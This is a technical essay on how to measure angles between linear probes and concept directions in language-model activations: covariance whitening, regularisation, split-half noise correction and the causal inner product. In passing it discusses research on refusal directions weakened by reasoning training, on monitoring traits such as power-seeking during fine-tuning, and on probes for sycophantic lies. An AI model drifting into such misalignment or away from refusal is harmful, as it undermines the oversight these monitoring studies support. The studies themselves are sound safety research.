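The results depend on whether the comparison uses the total covariance Σ or the within-class covariance Σ_W. Under Σ_W the cosine is exactly s/z, which doesn't level off as the AUROC does, and R² on the truthfulness data falls from 0.98 under Σ to 0.83. With s = 2 and z = 100, the candidate has an AUROC of 0.92 and is 45 degrees from the reference under Σ but 88.9 degrees from it under Σ_W. A study that reports a Mahalanobis angle should therefore say whether it subtracted the overall mean or each class's mean when computing the covariance.

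Using class-mean differences as probes lowered R² to 0.79. The derivation requires a reference w* proportional to Σ_W⁻¹δ, because then the inner product w'Σw* depends on the candidate w only through w'δ. With δ as the reference, the inner product is w'Σδ, which a high-variance direction unrelated to the label can dominate. Converting δ to the readout Σ⁻¹δ before comparing it with other probes fixes this, because Σ⁻¹δ and Σ_W⁻¹δ are parallel.

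A cosine near 1 means that the candidate is about as good as the best linear probe, but that probe may be poor if the classes are poorly separated. When z = 1, for example, the best linear probe has a cosine of 1 with the reference but an AUROC of only 0.76. Poor separation also gives each task its own slope. In synthetic data with z between 0.1 and 2, Ying and colleagues found that a single line fitted all the tasks with an R² of only 0.67.

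If a fraction π of the examples is positive, π(1 − π) replaces the 1/4 in the formulas. Unlike AUROC, correlation depends on how common the positives are. For a probe with s = 2 and a very large z, the angle to the reference is 45 degrees with balanced classes and 79 degrees when 1% of the examples are positive. In synthetic data with positive fractions from 50% down to 0.4%, R² was 0.84. Balancing the classes before estimating Σ removes the effect of the positive fraction.

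The assumption of normally distributed scores matters less. The relation remained close to linear in simulations that deliberately violated it.

### What the result supports

In the real data, every z was above 20 and the average in each setting was above 100, so the class means were on average over 100 within-class standard deviations apart. Ying and colleagues computed z on the same half of the data they used to fit the reference probe. That half had at most about 2,000 examples, while the activations had 3,584 to 8,192 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labels, so these values overstate how well the concepts separate in new data.

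If the reference probe nearly reproduces the labels on its own half of the data, the cosine is close to the correlation between the candidate's scores and those labels. The R² of 0.98 then largely means that a probe's success on one half of a dataset predicts its success on the other half, which isn't surprising. There is also little practical reason to use the cosine for forecasting, because computing it requires labels from the target dataset, and a researcher who has those labels can test the probe directly.

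The result is more useful as a reason to use Σ when interpreting angles between readouts. Euclidean cosines between the same pairs of weight vectors often failed to distinguish probes that transferred from probes that didn't. If two concepts count as related when a detector for one also detects the other, Σ is the better-supported metric.

The measure depends on the target dataset. Testing a truth probe on sycophantic lies uses the covariance of the sycophancy data, while testing a sycophancy probe on true statements uses the covariance of the truth data. The same two concepts can therefore have two different angles, just as transfer can work better in one direction than the other. Pooling the datasets would give a single angle, but that angle would not exactly describe transfer in either direction.

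Success at detection also doesn't imply that a direction will change the model's behaviour. In the earlier study, Ying and colleagues found a direction that separated truth from falsehood in every domain they trained on. Adding it to activations in Llama-3.1-8B reduced the model's preference for correct over incorrect answers, measured as a difference in log-probability, by an average of 0.07 on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one domain increased it by an average of 0.05. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which doesn't help on factual questions. Part of the failure could also come from using the readout w as a displacement, since the matching displacement is Σw.

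### From single probes to subspaces

Both studies compared single directions, but part of the derivation extends to subspaces. Suppose each example has q numerical labels, collected in a vector Y. Let K be the d-by-q matrix of covariances between the activations h and the labels. The least-squares readouts are the columns of W* = Σ⁻¹K. For any candidate set of readouts, the columns of a matrix W,

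W'ΣW* = W'K = Cov(W'h, Y).

The inner products between candidates and references are thus the covariances between the candidates' scores and the labels, as for a single probe. If the reference readouts reproduce the labels exactly, W*'ΣW* is the covariance matrix of the labels, and the cosines of the principal angles are the canonical correlations between the candidates' scores and the labels. Otherwise, both statements hold with the labels replaced by their best linear predictions.

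The angles between subspaces don't fully determine how well probes detect each concept. Suppose truth and politeness occur independently and are equally common, and the reference subspace contains a perfect readout for each. One candidate pair of probes predicts truth perfectly but carries no information about politeness. Its cosines with the reference subspace are 1 and 0, and its AUROCs are 1 for truth and 0.5 for politeness. In another pair, one probe correlates at 0.71 with truth and the other at 0.71 with politeness, with no other correlations. Its AUROCs are both about 0.92 if the errors are normally distributed. The average squared cosine is 0.5 for both pairs. Their full lists of angles differ, but a pair that detects only truth can have the same angles as one that detects only politeness. Distinguishing those pairs also requires the principal vectors.

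Unlike a transfer test, principal angles ignore signs, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.28 looks the same as one with 0.72. The earlier study's probe for lies told when the user expects falsehoods scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. With several probes, canonical correlation also chooses new weights for combining their scores. Small angles therefore mean that a new probe trained on those scores could work on the target task, even if the original probes fail when used unchanged.

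I know of no test that compares the principal angles between subspaces under Σ with transfer on real activations.

The closest evidence comes from Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They trained one set of probes to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose, then compared the subspaces spanned by each set's weights. Under the dot product, the average principal angle rose from 60–80 degrees in the middle layers to nearly 90 degrees in later layers, close to the 88.7 degrees they found for random subspaces.

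The two sets of probes must give related scores, even though those angles suggest that they have almost nothing in common. On TruthfulQA, one of the benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct option 59% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so accurate probes for the correct option and for the model's choice must often agree. Park and colleagues also projected the activations onto each subspace and compared the results using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same examples. CKA stayed between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. They attribute the contrast between the angles and CKA to the anisotropy of the residual stream.

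If we first whitened each set of projected activations, the CKA of two subspaces of equal dimension would equal their average squared cosine under Σ. Without whitening, CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions within each subspace, so we can't determine the angles from the reported values.

Across eight benchmarks, larger Euclidean angles were still associated with more frequent disagreement between the knowledge probe and the model's answers. The rank correlation was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 for Qwen2.5-7B, though the latter was not statistically significant. The study did not compare angles under Σ with disagreement, so we can't tell which metric predicts it better.

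Random readouts also overlap more under Σ than under the dot product. Their typical squared cosine is about tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)². If activations vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, this is 1/100, so the typical cosine is 0.1, an angle of 84.3 degrees. Under the dot product in 8,192 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.011, or 89.4 degrees. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares weight matrices by a data-weighted overlap and accounts for this effect by applying the same weighting to the random matrices in its baseline.

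### Whitening concept directions in practice

There is less evidence for using the inverse-Σ metric on activation directions. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues used it in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) to study why training on harmless reasoning examples can make a model comply with more harmful requests. In two Qwen2.5 models, they compared the mean activation difference between correct and incorrect solutions with the mean activation difference between refusing and complying. The cosine under Σ⁻¹ was negative from layer 10 onwards in the 3-billion-parameter model and from layer 4 onwards in the 7-billion-parameter model, where it reached −0.75. They interpret this as evidence that improving reasoning pushes activations away from refusal.

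The changes in activations after training only partly support that interpretation. Zhu and colleagues measured how far activations on harmful prompts moved along the refusal direction in the layers they judged most relevant to safety. In the larger model, activations moved away from refusal in all of these layers. In the smaller one, they moved towards refusal in some layers and away from it in others, and the average shift was near zero, although the cosine was negative throughout. The covariance was also estimated from only 600 prompts, far fewer than the number of dimensions, so the constant added to its diagonal determines the metric along most directions.

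Other studies use the word "whitening" for operations that don't involve Σ⁻¹. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) projected activations onto eight persona directions, such as "planner" and "verifier", and whitened the eight scores. This makes the scores nearly uncorrelated and puts them on a common scale, so that no persona ranks highly just because its scores vary more. But it only recombines the eight readouts, so it doesn't change their span or any principal angle between that span and another subspace. The study used the dot product to measure angles between the persona directions.

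Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, measured how fine-tuning shifted the average activation along seven trait directions, including honesty and power-seeking, in four models. Across 48 training runs, a single combination of the seven measurements accounted for 78.6% of the variance. The trait directions overlap, so one shift can register on several of them at once. Whitening, which corrects for this overlap, lowered the share to 56.9%, so some of the apparent dominance came from the choice of coordinates. Within each model, however, the share after whitening was still between 67% and 98%.

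The correction multiplies the seven measurements by G^(−1/2), where G is the matrix of dot products between the trait directions. This orthonormalises the directions under the dot product, so the whitened measurements are Euclidean coordinates within the span of the traits. The correction does not use the covariance of the activations.

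## Estimating the covariance and regularising the whitening

For activation directions, the metric is the inverse of an estimated covariance. The inverse gives the most weight to the directions with the least variance, which are also the hardest to estimate accurately from a limited sample. Readouts avoid this problem because their metric is the covariance Σ itself. When Ying and colleagues replaced the sample covariance with a regularised estimate, R² changed by at most 0.001 in each of their eight settings. The choice of data and regularisation therefore matters mainly for activation directions.

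### Which activations go into the covariance

The texts used to estimate the covariance should resemble those the question is about, because the spread of activations depends heavily on the texts. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) whitened the vectors that two image networks assign to six sets of pictures, including everyday scenes, pets and house numbers. For each set, they measured how much the whitened lengths varied compared with normally distributed data of the same covariance. This measure differed about nine times as much between sets as between two samples from the same set. A study that compares many pairs of concepts should use one covariance for all of them, since otherwise each angle is measured with a different metric.

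The activations should also come from the same token position as the concept directions, because activations from the last token of a prompt, from the last token of a response and averaged over a response have different covariances. Using every token of each text gives more activations, but neighbouring tokens share a context, so 100 tokens from one text provide less information about Σ than one token from each of 100 texts.

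The remaining choice is between the total covariance Σ and the within-class covariance Σ_W, which leaves out the concept's own variance. For readouts, angles computed with Σ predicted transfer better than angles computed with Σ_W, but for activation directions, using Σ pushes angles towards 90 degrees.

To see why, suppose we have already whitened with Σ_W, so that δ₁ has length z, and the data contain both classes of the first concept in equal numbers. The total covariance is then 1 in every direction except along δ₁, where it is 1 + z²/4. Whitening again shortens the component of every vector along δ₁ by a factor of √(1 + z²/4) and leaves the perpendicular component alone. If the angle between δ₁ and δ₂ was θ, its tangent grows by that factor:

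tan θ_Σ = √(1 + z²/4) · tan θ.

If both concepts vary, independently of each other and with the same z, then

cos θ_Σ = cos θ / (1 + (z²/4) sin²θ).

The table shows what happens to two concepts that are 45 degrees apart under the inverse of Σ_W.

| Variance left in the covariance | Angle at z = 4 | Angle at z = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither concept's | 45° | 45° |
| The first concept's | 65.9° | 84.3° |
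| Both concepts' | 76.4° | 89.2° |

The 89.2 degrees mostly reflects a dataset in which the concepts vary independently. *Whitening Spherical Gaussian Mixtures in the Large-Dimensional Regime* (Boudjemaa, Kalle and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses an extreme version of this effect. Its data form clusters, and whitening by the between-cluster covariance makes linearly independent cluster means exactly orthogonal, whatever their original angles. The within-class covariance is therefore the safer default for activation directions.

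### Too few examples

A covariance estimated from n activations has rank at most n − 1, because the centred activations sum to zero. If n ≤ d, at least d − n + 1 directions have a sample variance of zero, so the estimate has no inverse.

The sample covariance can be inaccurate even when there are more examples than dimensions. Suppose every direction truly has variance 1. In a large sample of n examples in d dimensions, with d/n = c < 1, the variances along the sample's principal components range from (1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)². With twice as many examples as dimensions, they run from 0.09 to 2.9, which gives a condition number of 34 when the true value is 1. With ten times as many, the condition number is still 3.7.

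Boudjemaa and colleagues derive how such errors change angles. For example, if two equally common clusters have means of length 1 with a cosine of 0.25 between them, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction, whitening with the true between-cluster covariance would bring the cosine to 0. With a covariance estimated from ten examples per dimension, their formula gives a cosine of 0.59, so whitening reduces the angle between the means. Their correction rescales the estimated eigenvalues and compensates for errors in the eigenvectors, but it assumes that the noise has equal variance in every direction, which isn't true of language-model activations.

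### What regularisation does to the small eigenvalues

The usual remedies differ in how they treat a direction whose sample variance v is small or zero. In the table, v̄ is the average variance over all directions.

| Method | Variance used in place of v | Weight of a direction with v = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | v + λ | 1/λ, the largest of all |
| Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | (1 − a)v + av̄ | 1/(av̄), the largest of all |
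| Diagonal covariance | Each coordinate's own variance, ignoring correlations | Depends on the coordinates involved |
| Truncation to the top k components | v for the top k, infinity for the rest | Zero |

Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage computes the fraction a from the data. *Multi-Target Shrinkage* (2014) describes its formula as a fast and accurate alternative to cross-validation. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) shrinks the within-class covariance of language-model representations towards the same target, because directions with almost no sample variance would otherwise produce artificially large scores. Multiplying M by a constant doesn't change any angle, so this shrinkage gives the same angles as a ridge of λ = av̄/(1 − a). Unlike a fixed ridge, it adapts to the scale of the activations. A fixed ridge of 0.001 is large when variances are near 0.001 and negligible when they are near 100. The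 Ledoit–Wolf formula minimises the expected error in Σ, which does not necessarily minimise the error in Σ⁻¹ or in an angle.

A diagonal covariance needs far fewer examples, since 600 are enough to estimate each normally distributed coordinate's variance to within about 6%. But using it only standardises each coordinate, which ignores correlations and fails the rotation test. For brain imaging, Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, mix about 40% of the diagonal estimate with 60% of the full one. This shrinkage towards the diagonal also fails the rotation test, but shrinkage towards a multiple of the identity passes it.

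Ridge and truncation make opposite assumptions about unmeasured directions. For example, if the sample covariance is diag(1, 1, 0), the third coordinate is unmeasured. The directions (1, 0, 0.1) and (0, 1, 0.1) are 89.4 degrees apart under the dot product.

| Setting | Angle |
|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 88.9° |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 84.3° |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 59.8° |
| Ridge, λ = 0.001 | 24.6° |
| Truncation to two components | 90° |

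The angle approaches the Euclidean one as λ grows. As λ shrinks towards zero with n ≤ d, directions outside the span of the centred activations dominate the inner product, and the angle approaches the Euclidean angle between the two vectors' components in those directions. A study should therefore report n, d and the angle at several values of λ, for instance from a thousandth of v̄ up to v̄ itself. If the angle changes as much as it does in this table, the regularisation determines the result, and no single value should be presented as the main finding.

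### Why whitening amplifies noise

Even a perfect estimate of Σ_W leaves errors in the directions themselves. Suppose we estimate δ from n examples of each class. Each class mean has an error with covariance Σ_W/n, so the error in their difference has covariance 2Σ_W/n. Whitening turns this into a variance of 2/n along each of the d dimensions, and the whitened estimate has an expected squared length of z² + 2d/n. Two estimates from separate sets of examples have independent errors, so their expected inner product is only z². Their cosine is therefore about

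r = z² / (z² + 2d/n).

For d = 4,096 and n = 500, the noise term 2d/n is 16.4. At z = 4, r is 0.49, so two estimates of the same direction are about 60 degrees apart. At z = 20, r is 0.96 and they are 16 degrees apart. With 50 examples per class and z = 4, the two estimates are 85 degrees apart, and a researcher who didn't know they came from the same concept would probably call them unrelated.

The same noise makes different concepts look further apart than they are. If two concepts have a true whitened cosine of c and equally reliable estimates, the measured cosine should be about cr. At z = 4 and n = 500, concepts 30 degrees apart would appear 65 degrees apart. Raising r to 0.9 takes 18d/z² examples per class, which is about 4,600 at z = 4 and about 180 at z = 20.

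Under the dot product, the noise term is 2 tr(Σ_W)/n, which comes mostly from high-variance directions. Whether whitening helps depends on which directions the concept lies in. Suppose 100 directions have variance 1 and the other 3,996 have variance 0.001, again with n = 500, so the Euclidean noise term is 0.42. For a displacement of length 4 within the first 100 directions, z = 4 and whitening lowers the cosine between two estimates from 0.97 to 0.49. For a displacement of length 0.63 among the other directions, z = 20 and whitening raises the cosine from 0.49 to 0.96. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) suggests that concepts in language models lie in low-variance directions, and that this may be why whitening improves sentence embeddings.

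Noise can also make concepts look related. Researchers often subtract the same neutral examples from several concepts, so the error in the neutral mean enters every concept's direction. This shared error adds d/n to the whitened inner product of any two directions. At z = 4 and n = 500, two unrelated concepts would have a cosine of 0.25.

### Correcting for noise with split halves

The bias comes from multiplying an error by itself, so the remedy is to multiply only estimates with independent errors:

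1. Fix M, using separate examples if possible.
2. Split the examples of each class at random into halves A and B, and compute each concept's direction in both halves. If two concepts share examples, use the same split for both.
3. For each concept, compute δ̂_A'Mδ̂_B, where δ̂ is an estimate of δ. Its expected value is the true squared length of δ under M.
4. For a pair of concepts, average the two products that take one concept from half A and the other from half B.
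5. Divide this average by the square root of the product of the two squared lengths from step 3. The result estimates the cosine.

With M = Σ_W⁻¹, step 3 gives what neuroscientists call a cross-validated squared Mahalanobis distance, though they usually also divide it by the number of dimensions. Walther and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis*, tested several dissimilarity measures in simulations and four brain-imaging datasets, and recommended this one over classifier accuracy and correlation distance. When two true means are the same, the cross-validated distance averages zero and so can be negative, whereas an ordinary distance between the noisy means is always above zero. The ratio in step 5 has the same form as the correction that *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025)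 derives for comparing the decision scores of two observers.

In the example with 500 examples per class and z = 4, each half has 250 per class. The two estimates of the same concept, one from each half, have a cosine of 0.33. For two concepts that are truly 30 degrees apart, the cosine across halves is 0.28, which corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. Dividing 0.28 by 0.33 recovers the true cosine of 0.87, apart from rounding.

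Splitting the data also removes the error from shared neutral examples, because the neutral mean in half A is independent of the one in half B. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) shows a similar effect in simulated data that contained only noise, with a slight correlation between neighbouring conditions. Ordinary distances favoured one of two candidate models in about 77% of simulations, while cross-validated distances favoured each model in half of them.

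Splitting the data increases the variance of the estimate. With M independent parts (M here is the number of parts, not the metric), the component of the variance that comes from multiplying noise by noise is M/(M − 1) times as large as for the ordinary estimate. This component doubles with two parts and rises by 11% with ten.

The correction becomes unreliable when the concept is weak. For whitened half-estimates with 250 examples per class, the 2016 formula for the variance of an inner product gives a standard error of 0.72 when the true squared length is 16, which is a small relative error. At z = 0.5, the true squared length is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.52, so about three in ten estimates would be negative and leave the cosine undefined.

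*Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (Caplette and Lippé, 2026) discusses this problem for correlations between brain patterns. An earlier method put cross-validated estimates in the denominator and had to force them to stay positive. Caplette and Lippé instead subtract the correlation between conditions from the correlation between repeats of the same condition, which avoids small denominators but does not remove all the bias.

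Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found that the division can fail badly in practice. For each of 100 image classes, they corrected the correlation between two measures of how difficult images are for a classifier. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They prove that the mean squared error can be infinite even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs. They propose correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the reliabilities' upper confidence bounds. In simulations with 500 items, this cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048, and with few items and low reliability it mostly left the correlation uncorrected. For whitened angles, one could similarly correct only when the squared lengths are several standard errors above zero, and otherwise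 report that the data can't distinguish orthogonal concepts from noisy ones.

For subspaces spanned by several mean differences, the same products across halves can replace the entries of A'MA, B'MB and A'MB in the formula for principal angles. The entries are then unbiased, but the angles are not exactly unbiased, because the smallest angle still comes from the best match, which may be partly due to noise. This substitution doesn't work for principal components, because the components from the two halves may be in a different order or mixed with one another. The angles between the two halves' subspaces for the same concept still show how much of the separation between concepts could be noise.

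The separate examples in step 1 matter because whitening a sample with its own total covariance forces some statistics to fixed values. Ahnouch and Elaachak correlated the whitened length of image vectors with their alignment to the leading component. The correlation was −0.45 when they estimated the whitening on one half of the data and applied it to the other, and close to zero when they estimated it on the same images they whitened.

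### How whitening redistributes length

Ahnouch and Elaachak also measured which directions dominate after whitening. They used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to compute an embedding vector for each of 5,000 photographs. The top 95 of the 768 principal components carried 66% of the average squared length before whitening and 12% afterwards. In DINOv2, an image network trained without text, the share of the top 205 components fell from 69% to 27%.

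Whitening gives every component a variance of 1, so the top k of d components must hold k/d of the squared length, which is 12% for k = 95 and d = 768. The sampling error in a whitened mean difference is spread the same way, so 88% of it lies in the other 673 directions. With 500 examples per class, keeping only the top 95 components would cut the noise term from 3.1 to 0.4.

But those 673 directions contain more than noise. In a smaller CLIP model, the whitened length outside the leading components distinguished everyday scenes from other kinds of images with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.41 for the length within them. Truncation would discard that information. However, the length in the trailing components was a measure of how unusual an image was, and this doesn't show that particular concepts lie there. To check whether a given concept does, a researcher can compute the cross-validated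 squared length of its direction separately in the leading and trailing components.

### A safety direction whitened with 600 activations

The whitened cosines that Zhu and colleagues report between reasoning and refusal directions depend on most of these choices. At each layer, they added a ridge of 0.001 to the covariance of their 600 activations. The activations have 2,048 dimensions in the smaller Qwen2.5 model and 3,584 in the larger one, so at least 1,449 directions (71%) and 2,985 directions (83%), respectively, have no sample variance. The ridge alone sets the variance along these directions to 0.001, which gives them a weight of 1,000, the highest in the metric.

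Zhu and colleagues note that the condition number stayed below 400,000, which ensures numerical stability. That limits rounding error but doesn't show whether 600 examples are enough to estimate the covariance. If the measured directions all had a variance of 0.1, a vector with just 1% of its squared length in the unmeasured directions would get half of its whitened squared length from them. The reported cosines may therefore largely be Euclidean cosines between the parts of the two concept directions that the 600 activations did not cover.

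Both concept directions probably have sizeable parts of this kind, because they were computed from different data than the covariance. The covariance was estimated from the last tokens of 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The refusal direction comes from comparing the last tokens of complete responses to a different set of harmful prompts, and the reasoning direction comes from comparing correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics and science problems. The covariance also includes the variance due to harmfulness, because the harmful and harmless prompts were mixed without subtracting each group's mean. Whitening therefore shrinks anything the two directions share with harmfulness.

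The ridge is also the same at every layer, although the scale of the activations changes with depth. In the larger model, the cosine becomes much more negative in the later layers, and some of that trend could come from the changing metric. The negative sign may still be correct. Repeating the calculation with several ridges, and with a within-class covariance estimated from many more response tokens, would show whether the sign and the trend hold.

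### Comparing subspaces from different layers

Zhu and colleagues always compared two directions within the same layer, so each cosine uses a single metric. If a study compares subspaces from different layers and whitens each by its own layer's covariance, the angle between them depends on an arbitrary choice.

A matrix W whitens the activations whenever W'W = Σ⁻¹. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) points out that QW then whitens them too, for any rotation Q. Within one layer, Q cancels out of every dot product. Between layers with whitening matrices W₁ and W₂, the dot product is u'W₁'W₂v, and rotating only one of the matrices changes it.

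For example, suppose layer 1 has variance 4 along (1, 0) and 1 along (0, 1), while layer 2 has variance 4 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). The angle between (1, 0) in layer 1 and (1, 1) in layer 2 then depends on the whitening method. One common method uses the symmetric matrix Σ^(−1/2), as *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) does. This matrix shortens both vectors without changing their directions, so they stay 45 degrees apart. Another common method uses the principal components as the new axes, which puts both vectors along the first axis and makes the angle zero.

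Always using the symmetric whitening matrix makes the angle reproducible, but the two layers still have different metrics. If layer 1 has equal variances and layer 2 has variances of 100 and 1, the direction (1, 1) in layer 1 is 39 degrees from the same direction in layer 2 after whitening, so an angle of zero no longer means that the subspaces share a direction.

When the two subspaces come from different layers of the same residual stream, the simplest solution is to use one metric for both. All layers share the same coordinates, so a researcher can scale the two within-class covariances to the same total variance, average them, and use the inverse of the average as the metric.

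Separate networks, or separate training runs, have no common coordinates and need an explicit map. *Concepts Whisper* carries a direction v from a source space to a target space with

Σ_target^(1/2) Q' Σ_source^(−1/2) v,

where Q is a rotation. The angle can then use the inverse covariance of the target space alone. The rotation still matters, but it is now a stated part of the method, and the researcher can fit it to activations from the same inputs and test it on inputs left out of the fit. Li and Ni did this for an image classifier trained several times from different random seeds. They fitted rotations on half of the test images. On the other half, the average reliability of single coordinates across training runs rose from 0.003 to 0.813.

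Comparing scores avoids having to choose a rotation. A researcher can convert each direction to its readout Σ⁻¹δ, score the same examples in both spaces and correlate the scores. For subspaces, the canonical correlations between the two sets of scores replace the cosines. In both cases, the concepts need to vary independently across the examples.

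## The causal inner product for language models

The causal inner product comes from the model's output layer, so unlike an activation covariance, it doesn't depend on a sample of texts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) starts from the fact that a language model's output doesn't determine an inner product, then uses the meanings of words to narrow the choice.

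### What the softmax leaves open

A language model ends by comparing its final activation h, taken after the last normalisation, with an unembedding vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability of y is proportional to exp(h'γ(y)), a formula known as the softmax. The log-odds of one token over another are therefore

h'(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

A difference between unembedding vectors is thus a readout of h, like a probe's weights, while a difference between two final activations is an activation direction.

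Now take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector β, and replace γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β and h with A^(−T)h. The product h'γ(y) becomes h'γ(y) + h'A⁻¹β. The extra term is the same for every token, so it cancels from the probabilities. Training rewards only the probabilities, so it can't favour one choice of A over another, yet A changes the angles between unembedding vectors. In the residual stream, RMSNorm ruled out every A except rotations and scalings. Nothing normalises h between this point and the softmax, so that argument for the dot product doesn't apply here. (Some models, such as Gemma, reuse the unembedding vectors as input embeddings, which leaves them less freedom.)

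The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Yao and colleagues describe it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. In Park, Choe and Veitch's version, two sets of coordinates count as the same whenever some A and β transform one into the other.

### Concepts as pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch define a concept as a feature of the output that can change while everything else stays fixed. They specify it by counterfactual pairs of words, such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen") for male⇒female. If the differences γ("woman") − γ("man"), γ("queen") − γ("king") and so on are all positive multiples of one vector γ_W, then γ_W is the concept's unembedding direction.

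This vector works as a probe because, if the next word must be "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are a positive multiple of h'γ_W. An ordinary probe can also pick up correlated concepts. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for sex could learn to detect French. Using word pairs avoids this because both words in a pair are in the same language.

A concept also has a steering direction v_W. Adding it to an activation changes that concept in the output but no other concept that could vary independently. Researchers could look for this direction using pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", but texts that differ in exactly one respect are hard to find.

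Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. For example, male⇒female and English⇒French are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable.

Suppose W and Z are separable. Adding v_W to h changes the log-odds between two words that differ only in Z by a multiple of v_W'γ_Z. Steering should leave Z alone and increase W, so

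v_W'γ_Z = 0 and v_W'γ_W > 0.

### Making separable concepts orthogonal

Each of these conditions multiplies an activation direction by a readout, so no inner product is needed, but comparing γ_W with γ_Z requires a metric M. Park, Choe and Veitch call M a causal inner product if γ_W'Mγ_Z = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z.

They prove that such an M turns unembedding directions into steering directions: v_W = Mγ_W, up to scale. Mγ_W meets both conditions on v_W because its product with γ_W is γ_W'Mγ_W, which is positive, and its product with γ_Z is γ_W'Mγ_Z, which is zero. Only one direction can meet these conditions if W has d − 1 separable concepts whose unembedding directions form a basis together with γ_W. A researcher could then compute a steering vector from word pairs alone.

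By the earlier Gram matrix argument, any few dozen linearly independent directions are orthogonal under some M, so the existence of a causal inner product for that many concepts is no evidence about the model. A meaningful test requires choosing M without using those concepts.

### An explicit form from the vocabulary

Park, Choe and Veitch obtain such an M by making one more assumption. They assume that, for a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, the scores v_W'γ and v_Z'γ of separable concepts are independent, although the proof only needs them to be uncorrelated. For example, learning that a random word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption applies to the vocabulary, not to running text, where the scores could well be correlated.

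Let Σ_γ be the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. Suppose d mutually separable concepts have unembedding directions that form a basis, and let these be the columns of G, each scaled to length 1 under M. Orthogonality means that G'MG = I. The steering directions are the columns of MG, and their scores are uncorrelated, so

G'MΣ_γMG = D⁻¹

for some diagonal matrix D with positive entries. Since MG = (G')⁻¹, this gives Σ_γ = GD⁻¹G', and therefore

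G'Σ_γ⁻¹G = D.

D is diagonal, so the d concepts are also orthogonal under Σ_γ⁻¹. Park, Choe and Veitch use this metric, which corresponds to D = I. The inner product of two unembedding directions is then γ_W'Σ_γ⁻¹γ_Z, and the steering direction is v_W = Σ_γ⁻¹γ_W. Because the vocabulary is the whole population, Σ_γ has no sampling error, unlike an activation covariance.

Park, Choe and Veitch choose D = I for convenience and say they have no principle for it. M has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and requiring the d concepts to be orthogonal imposes d(d − 1)/2 constraints. The remaining d degrees of freedom are one length for each concept. Changing these lengths keeps the d concepts orthogonal but affects other angles.

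Suppose g₁ and g₂ are orthogonal, and a third concept lies along g₁ + g₂. If g₁ and g₂ have the same length, the third concept is 45 degrees from g₁. If g₁ is ten times as long as g₂, the angle is 5.7 degrees, and if it is a tenth as long, the angle is 84.3 degrees. g₁ and g₂ are orthogonal under all three metrics. We can therefore use the causal argument to predict which angles should be 90 degrees, but any other angle depends on D.

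Σ_γ also has an interpretation that needs none of the causal assumptions. Adding an activation direction v to h changes the logit of token y, its score before the softmax, by v'γ(y). For two activation directions, v₁'Σ_γv₂ is the covariance of these changes over the vocabulary, so the cosine under Σ_γ is their correlation. Two directions are close under this metric if they raise and lower the logits of the same tokens. Every token counts equally, even one that the model would never output in the context, whereas a Fisher information metric weights tokens by their predicted probabilities.

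### Tests on Llama-2

Park, Choe and Veitch tested the metric on Llama-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts: 22 from a standard set of word analogies, four pairs of languages, and a contrast between common words and rarer synonyms. Each concept had 4 to 63 pairs of single-token words.

To check that the pairs shared a direction, they left out one pair at a time, averaged the differences of the other pairs, and projected the omitted pair's difference onto this average. For every concept except thing⇒part (such as "bus" and "seats"), the projections were clearly larger than those of random word pairs.

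Most concepts were nearly orthogonal under Σ_γ⁻¹, and the exceptions mostly made sense. Verb forms overlapped with one another, as did language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules.

Steering also worked as predicted. After the prompt "Long live the", adding the male⇒female steering direction to h made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". Across 15 prompts, the same direction barely changed the odds of "King" versus "king".

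However, this isn't independent evidence for the metric. Adding v_W changes the log-odds between two words by

γ_W'Σ_γ⁻¹(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)),

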